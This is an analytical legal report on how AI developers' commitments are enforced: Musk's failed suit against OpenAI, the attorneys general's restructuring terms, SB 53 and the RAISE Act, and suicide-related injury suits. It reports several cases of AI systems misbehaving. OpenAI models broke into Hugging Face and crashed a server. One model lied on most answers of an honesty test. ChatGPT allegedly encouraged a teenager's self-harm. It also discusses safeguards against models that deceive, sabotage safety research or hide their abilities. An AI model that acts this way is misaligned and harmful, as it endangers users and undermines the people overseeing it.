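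Lawyers disagree about whether donors belong in that group. Under the older view, donors have no more stake in money they have given away than anyone else does, and the second edition of the Restatement (1959) expressly excluded them. The current edition allows the person who set up a charitable trust to sue, on the grounds that society has an interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations and in better enforcement of such trusts. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court had already let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had funded, which it said the university had not filled with anyone qualified.

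OpenAI's lawyers replied that California had never adopted the new rule on donors. They also argued that the university case was different because a written agreement there provided for the money to go elsewhere if the university broke the conditions. Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk, citing "the modern trend". Her reading of the state cases is reasonable, but it is a federal judge's prediction about state law. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court remarked that donors have an interest in how a charity uses their gifts, but that remark was not part of what it decided.

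OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not paid it directly. Some of his money went through another nonprofit, YC.org, and some through donor-advised funds at Fidelity and Vanguard. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money, and then recommends which charities should receive it. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a donor could not sue over the fees such a fund charged. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's case was different because he was suing the charity that had received the money rather than the funds, and because they had followed his recommendations. She added that the rule OpenAI proposed would significantly reduce the enforcement of many charitable trusts.

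### Unjust enrichment and the claim against Microsoft

A claim for unjust enrichment allows a plaintiff, even without a contract, to recover a benefit that the defendant received at the plaintiff's expense and unfairly kept. Musk argued that OpenAI took his money based on an understanding they had about the nonprofit, then broke that understanding. He did not have to prove that he had expected to be paid.

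To win against Microsoft, Musk had to show that the company knew, rather than vaguely suspected, that OpenAI was breaching a duty, and that it substantially helped OpenAI do so. His best evidence was a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft answered that OpenAI had assured it in their contracts that the deals broke no obligation to anyone. It also said that none of Microsoft's witnesses recalled hearing of a duty to Musk. Gonzalez Rogers considered this a fair dispute for trial.

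### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened on 27 April 2026 with Musk as the first witness. His lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly told the jurors, "You can't steal a charity." Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's side denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and stopped paying when they refused.

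OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the nonprofit had benefited greatly from the change, since its stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026)). This is a good answer if the mission was to gather resources for a charitable purpose, but a weaker one if the mission was to keep the technology open and out of investors' control, because a charity can grow rich while failing to do either. The jurors would have had to choose between these views of the mission to decide whether OpenAI had breached the trust.

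Judges alone traditionally decide claims for breach of trust, so the nine jurors served as an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge could accept or reject. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that they began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and had finished by 10:23. They unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, without reaching the merits (The Decoder, 2026).

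Judge Gonzalez Rogers was hearing evidence about what OpenAI might have to pay when the clerk interrupted with news of the jury's verdict. Musk's expert witness had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk wanted up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit business. Gold and Delouya reported for CNN that the judge accepted the jury's findings as the court's own. She immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

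### What Musk knew by August 2021

A statute of limitations is a deadline for suing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The period normally starts when the wrong is complete. But under California's discovery rule, it does not start until the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to, so that a defendant cannot escape a lawsuit by hiding what it did. A plaintiff has reason to discover the wrong once they have enough information to make a reasonable person investigate, even if they do not yet have proof.

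The trust claim was late if Musk had enough information before 5 August 2021, three years before the federal filing. The website devtake gives the other cut-off dates as 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which he sued three months after suing OpenAI.

Musk testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". In August 2018, six months after Musk left the board, Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary, and in March 2019 a draft of the public announcement. Musk replied to neither, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July 2019. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "the opposite of open"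 and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment to OpenAI the same month.

Musk replied that the wrong was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, he said, OpenAI gave up its limits on investors' profits. He also argued that OpenAI had hidden how far it had already moved from its nonprofit mission. Altman had written to him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their profits was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit transferred all its staff and "substantially all" its intellectual property to the new business. Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap.

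These omissions were serious and were part of the reason the judge had let the case go to trial. But under the discovery rule, the limitations period could start before Musk knew everything. The jurors concluded that he had had enough information years earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). That conclusion is hard to fault, because his comments in September 2020 amount to a short version of the complaint he filed four years later. Counting from the state suit he withdrew would not have helped him much, because it would have moved the cut-off only to early 2021.

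### The difficulty of suing over a slow change

An organisation can abandon its mission in steps that each look defensible. If Musk had sued in March 2019, OpenAI could have pointed out that its nonprofit still controlled the new subsidiary, that investors' profits were capped, and that it had publicly promised to put its mission ahead of their returns. Charities often own businesses, so a judge might well have found no breach. By 2023 the change was much easier to prove, but a donor who had watched it since 2019 might already have missed the deadline to sue.

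Musk could have waited for the $10 billion deal that he considered decisive and still sued in time on the trust claim. The three-year deadline, counted from his September 2020 comments, would have expired in September 2023, eight months after the deal. He waited until 2024, by which time he had founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. Deadlines exist partly to prevent such delays, because other people make plans in the meantime. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and many employees joined on the assumption that its structure was lawful.

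The deadline for suing is hardest on insiders. A founder who negotiated with the management has better evidence of a promise than a small donor has, but usually learns sooner that the organisation is moving away from it. A small donor who knew nothing of the subsidiary's terms could plausibly argue that the limitation period started later, but might struggle to show that such a modest gift came with conditions.

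Courts could ease the problem by treating each new step as a separate breach with its own deadline for suing. California courts already do this for some recurring obligations. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the state's Supreme Court let a customer sue over recent overcharges even though the overcharging began years earlier. A duty to keep a charity's assets on mission could work the same way. But a donor would have to show that the latest step was a new wrong, and probably could not undo the earlier ones. Donors can protect themselves better with a signed gift agreement that defines a breach. They can also ask the charity to agree in writing to suspend the deadline while the two sides negotiate.

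### Two readings of the verdict

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "a substantive one". Savitt was right that the jurors had to judge the facts, because they heard Musk's explanation for the delay and rejected it. But both men also made claims that went beyond the verdict. Savitt told reporters the jurors had found that OpenAI was "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", although they had answered no question about that. Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

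Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, interpret the verdict as being about "timing, not purpose". The two law professors add that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was unusually well placed to try, because he could afford any lawyer, he had years of correspondence with the founders, and the judge accepted his standing. But he was also a competitor, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

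### What came out in evidence

The trial made public a good deal about OpenAI that a settlement or an early dismissal would not have revealed. The most damaging evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, around the time he and Altman were reassuring Musk, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a "b-corp" (a company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI did not convert within three months, and it created the for-profit subsidiary 16 months after November 2017. The notes are strong evidence that its leaders doubted their own assurances, but weaker evidence that they had a settled plan to deceive Musk.

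Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Jurors heard that Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies that had since made large deals with OpenAI. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described why the board had dismissed Altman in 2023, days before he returned and they lost their seats. This information is useful to anyone judging whether OpenAI's nonprofit can restrain its management, but its disclosure at trial came too late to affect the restructuring, because the attorneys general had settled their terms six months earlier.

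The three weeks of testimony revealed much less about whether OpenAI was building AI safely, as it was founded to do. Each side accused the other of not caring enough about safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence on the subject and would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". Her restrictions were consistent with the claims, since Musk's two conditions concerned openness and nonprofit status.

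### The appeal

Gonzalez Rogers told the parties that she would confirm the dismissal in a brief written ruling, and Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. On 26 May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case, on his antitrust claims. That phase could delay an appeal, because a party in federal court must normally wait until the judge has decided every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them.

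Musk's chances on appeal look poor. Appeals judges rarely overturn a finding about what someone knew and when, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. He would do better to argue that she misstated the law to the jury, such as when the limitations period begins for a breach that happens in stages. Even if he succeeded, he would probably need a new trial to establish that the trust existed and that OpenAI had breached it. OpenAI could also ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the dismissal on the ground that a donor in his position had no right to sue.

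## State officials as enforcers: OpenAI's restructuring and California's frontier AI law

While Musk was suing OpenAI over its nonprofit mission, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were negotiating with the company about it. They had two advantages over him. Nobody could dispute their right to enforce a charity's purposes, and California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, while Musk had three. In October 2025 they let OpenAI restructure in return for written safety terms. Since January 2026, a state law known as SB 53 has also allowed California's attorney general to seek penalties from a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. No suit by either official over the OpenAI terms or SB 53 appears to have become public.

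### Why the job falls to attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders to sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the state acts for the public the charity is meant to benefit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California Attorney General Rob Bonta has authority over charities that operate or hold assets in his state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. His memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (2025) cites the state law that makes him primarily responsible for ensuring that charities follow their founding documents.

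An attorney general can demand documents before suing and does not have to show a personal injury. But normally nobody can force an attorney general to act, and elected officials consider more than a charity's mission. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and its first term concerns keeping the company's headquarters in California.

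Jennings began her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI proposed in 2025 that the nonprofit instead control a new public benefit corporation. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal and spent months negotiating. OpenAI's memorandum with Bonta's office is dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. The two officials got these terms by agreement, so no judge had to decide whether the original plan was lawful.

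### The safety terms

OpenAI agreed to put a rule about safety and security decisions in the certificate of incorporation of its new public benefit corporation. In making these decisions, directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest". On most other matters, they weigh profit against the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the nonprofit. It oversees safety in model development and deployment across the whole group, and a contract between the nonprofit and the business must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all board meetings of the for-profit company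 but may not be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director also had to be someone who did not serve on the for-profit board.

These terms do not make clear whether the committee can stop a model's training as well as its release. The approval right seems to extend to development, but the memorandum mentions halting only a release. The difference became important in July 2026 because one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased.

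OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Jennings secured notice of significant governance changes too. Notice gives an attorney general time to object or sue, but not the power to veto a change. OpenAI does not have to notify California before it rewrites its safety framework.

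| Term | Who could sue | Likely court |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Either attorney general; possibly shareholders | San Francisco Superior Court or Delaware Court of Chancery |
| Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Either attorney general; the nonprofit, under its contract with the company | The same courts, unless the contract names another |
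| Committee chair and one other director stay off the company's board | Either attorney general | The same courts |
| Notice of major changes | The attorney general who should have received it | San Francisco for California; Chancery for Delaware |

The California memorandum would be the easiest to enforce. OpenAI and the attorney general agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve disputes under it, and neither can end the memorandum without the other's consent. Donors, users and employees are not parties. They could argue that the state made the agreement for their benefit, but courts rarely let members of the public enforce a government contract on that basis. Jennings could probably sue the nonprofit's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes, for neglecting the nonprofit's mission.

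The nonprofit could also sue its subsidiary or replace the subsidiary's directors. But in September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the subsidiary's board, so most of them would be suing over decisions they had taken part in. Outside shareholders have little reason to enforce a rule that requires directors to ignore shareholders' profits.

Under these terms, a judge could much more easily decide whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice, which is a simple question of fact, than whether its directors thought only about the mission. Judges also usually defer to a board's informed decisions, so an attorney general would probably need minutes or emails showing that the directors had approved a risky model to protect revenue.

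### OpenAI's record under the terms

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said he had met no resistance.

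Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose lawyers opposed the restructuring, published the most detailed review. Its November 2025 *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) had called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal. By September 2026 the campaign considered OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with most of the terms, but "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters. It cited the Hugging Face incident. In late June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the models' tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

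These decisions look careless in hindsight, but they do not prove that anyone put profit first. Engineers may have misjudged the danger, and the rule applies to directors. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. It found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, although its members are part-time. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director.

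Bonta and Jennings are better placed to investigate. California's memorandum entitles Bonta's office to meet senior managers every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions. The campaign's review mentions no enforcement action by either official. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged deception and harm to Floridians, not over the restructuring terms.

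### California's SB 53

SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework legally enforceable. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

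A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using a model internally. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

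The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, or whether a large developer is following its framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. Because the exemption covers only statements, a developer that fails to follow its framework cannot escape liability merely by showing good faith, though good faith might affect how severe the court considers the violation.

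The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million and had no good-faith exemption, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a release that lacks several required safeguards as one violation or count each missing safeguard separately. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so a customer with a claim under consumer deception law could still bring it and cite the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence.

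Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents have a separate right to sue. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a suspected violation or a specific danger of catastrophe. If an employee proves that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order early in the case, and it stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

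Such a case could bring a company's safety practices into court without the attorney general's involvement. But the employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe there was a violation, so a judge could rule for the employee without deciding whether the developer broke the law. The protection is also narrow. Legislators removed contractors from it, and employees outside safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

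### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is closely modelled on SB 53. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them, and only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. New York's law is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

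The bill that New York's legislature originally passed set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. It also banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have required a court to judge whether a release was too dangerous. The final law lacks that ban, so New York judges, much like California's, will compare a developer's conduct with a document the developer wrote.

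### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

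The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had omitted some of those safeguards. When cybersecurity risk is High, the framework requires protection against the model itself (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). This is meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project also relied on the system card. In the group's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that OpenAI announced the safeguards in the card's introduction but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

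OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had intended to require these extra safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was using substitute measures.

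The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, and the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler did not find the text ambiguous.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still referred to the violation only as something "some have claimed".

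If the attorney general did sue, OpenAI's best defence would probably be fair notice, the principle that the state should not punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. That defence would be awkward because OpenAI wrote the rule itself. In contract disputes, courts often read ambiguous language against the party that drafted it, and the legislature directed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally. SB 53 also contains no instruction to defer to a developer's reading of its own framework. A judge might still give weight to OpenAI's experts on the technical question of whether the model was autonomous, while deciding independently what the framework required.

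The statement about "activating the associated safeguards" could support a second claim, that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance. OpenAI would have a better defence against this claim because it disclosed its interpretation in the same document. It could therefore argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

A similar accusation about a newer model would be harder to bring. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that one of OpenAI's internal models seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had adequate safeguards. By then OpenAI had published its separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, that document omits the promise, so OpenAI could argue that breaking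 it would not violate the law.

The attorney general could answer that the statutory definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, is broad enough to cover the Preparedness Framework too. The attorney general could also argue that the ban on misleading statements applies to any document, so OpenAI would risk liability if it told the public it was following the Preparedness Framework when it was not. Both arguments are plausible, but no court has ruled on either.

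### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer whose framework omits a required subject, or one that fails to follow its framework, but not one that sets its standards too low. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of being sued by promising less. Johnston summarized the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

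xAI's framework illustrates the problem. In August 2025 the company published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the rule did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. Today a numerical rule like this one would give the attorney general a fairly simple case, and xAI could avoid the risk by deleting the number.

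Google's framework gives it more discretion, calling for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, which then scored more than twice as high as the older Gemini 3 Pro on a difficult reasoning test. Google first said that evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later said that it had done additional ones. A judge could well call such an improvement "material", but Google would have far more grounds for argument than a developer that had missed a numerical limit.

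Gallagher thinks Anthropic's response to SB 53 confirms the objection. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. But Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept separate documents for another reason. A company that fears a penalty for every departure from its plan may not want to publish an ambitious one, even if it intends to follow it.

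The policy writer Dean Ball has defended the law's lack of detailed standards, arguing that AI changes too quickly for legislators to define the best safety practices and that technologists should lead. This is a good reason for legislators not to write technical rules, but it does not explain why each company should write its own. Gallagher compares AI safety to financial reporting, in which companies follow accounting rules written by an independent board under a federal regulator. If AI safety had a comparable standard, courts could apply rules that the defendant could not change.

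SB 53 has some value even without such a standard. Before the law, an outsider who caught a developer ignoring its framework could do little except complain. Now the developer must publish and justify any material change to the framework, and it can face a penalty for lying about its compliance. The penalty is unlikely to deter a company valued at $852 billion, as OpenAI was in March 2026. An official finding that the company had misled the public might do more damage, especially before a planned sale of shares.

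OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, a year after lobbying against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Because the statute would impose these duties, a developer could not weaken them by revising its framework. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said the duties could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that would struggle to afford compliance.

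### Federal challenges

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when he ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court. But an executive order cannot preempt a state law unless Congress has given the president that power. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that would do so.

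The task force's first target appears to have been a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Axios noted was the only state law named in Trump's order. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and later that month the Justice Department asked to join the case. The department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making AI companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled.

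The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If it did, the Colorado argument would not help it much, because neither law requires developers to prevent discrimination. A challenger would more likely argue that forcing a company to publish a safety framework violates its freedom of speech, or that one state is regulating the whole country's AI industry.

xAI is already testing the speech argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, as the law firm Jenner & Block explained in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. California told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).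 A ruling for xAI could weaken SB 53's publication requirements. It would pose less of a threat to the ban on false statements, because the First Amendment gives misleading commercial claims little protection.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would preempt state laws like Colorado's where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to do this. A court would not have to accept the agency's view, since judges now interpret statutes for themselves.

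Congress is the more serious threat to these laws. A House draft in June would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November that it set only a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the bill would go before a Democratic-controlled House in January.

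If Congress adopted Trahan's version, somebody would still have to decide which state laws were more protective. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is easy to compare with a federal one, but a developer's duty to follow a framework it wrote itself is harder to rank. The bill would also preserve laws that apply to everyone, not just AI developers. These include charity law, so the attorneys general could probably still enforce OpenAI's restructuring terms even if Congress overrode SB 53.

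## Injury suits against OpenAI and Character.AI: safety statements as evidence

Injured users can sue an AI developer for negligence or under product liability law, which holds companies responsible for dangerous products, and use the developer's safety commitments as evidence. They do not need a promise or contract from the developer, and the developer cannot end the case by pointing out that it was free to rewrite its policy. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the main allegations is that OpenAI rewrote its policy.

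### The Raine family's allegations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco state court that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and gave him encouragement and information that contributed to his death. They say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

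The Raines allege defective design and failure to warn, under both negligence and strict product liability. Negligence requires proof of carelessness, while strict liability can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. The Raines also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their wrongful death claim covers their own losses as parents, and their "survival" claim covers what Adam could have sued for if he had lived.

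Much of the plaintiffs' case comes from documents OpenAI published about how ChatGPT should behave. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. Under its mental health guidance, ChatGPT was supposed to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading about taking "extra care in risky situations".

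The Raines describe this change as removing a rule against any discussion of suicide. The 2022 text they quote is narrower. It covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a user can talk about feeling suicidal without asking for such content. OpenAI could also defend the change as kinder than a flat refusal. In a letter cited in the complaint, clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately direct suicidal users to human help, which is different from declining to answer. But the letter doesn't support continuing the conversation for months, and the February version barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the Raines' account of the chats is accurate, ChatGPT broke that rule.

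The Raines allege that Altman moved the GPT-4o launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. They contrast this with the Preparedness Framework, which they say required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems.

That framework fits the Raines' case poorly because it covers catastrophic risks, not conversations with a suicidal teenager. Even if OpenAI broke it, they would have to show that proper testing would have revealed the danger to Adam. A later OpenAI document helps them somewhat. They say GPT-4o scored 100% on single-question tests about self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. This suggests that OpenAI needed a different kind of test at least as much as more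 time.

### OpenAI's answer

In a court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

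OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and included an instruction not to rely on ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's account of the filing.

OpenAI's causation argument is serious. A jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death of Adam, who was already at risk, and the many referrals to help are evidence for OpenAI. The argument from the terms of use is weaker. Under California law, manufacturers are expected to allow for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had written rules for ChatGPT about exactly this kind of conversation. Adam was also a minor, and California generally lets minors cancel contracts. If the minor dies, the heirs can do so.

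On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the case coordinated with the other California suits over ChatGPT and mental health, so that one judge could handle their common issues. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that Murphy had paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, said the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

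By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By then Microsoft was also a defendant. Coordination saves the families from proving the same facts about GPT-4o separately, but it can delay individual cases.

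### Proving that the company knew

A safety statement can show that a developer knew of a danger. To win their strict liability claim for failure to warn, the Raines must prove that the risk was known or knowable when OpenAI supplied ChatGPT, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the harm. Knowledge also matters to punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence of conduct worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard for safety.

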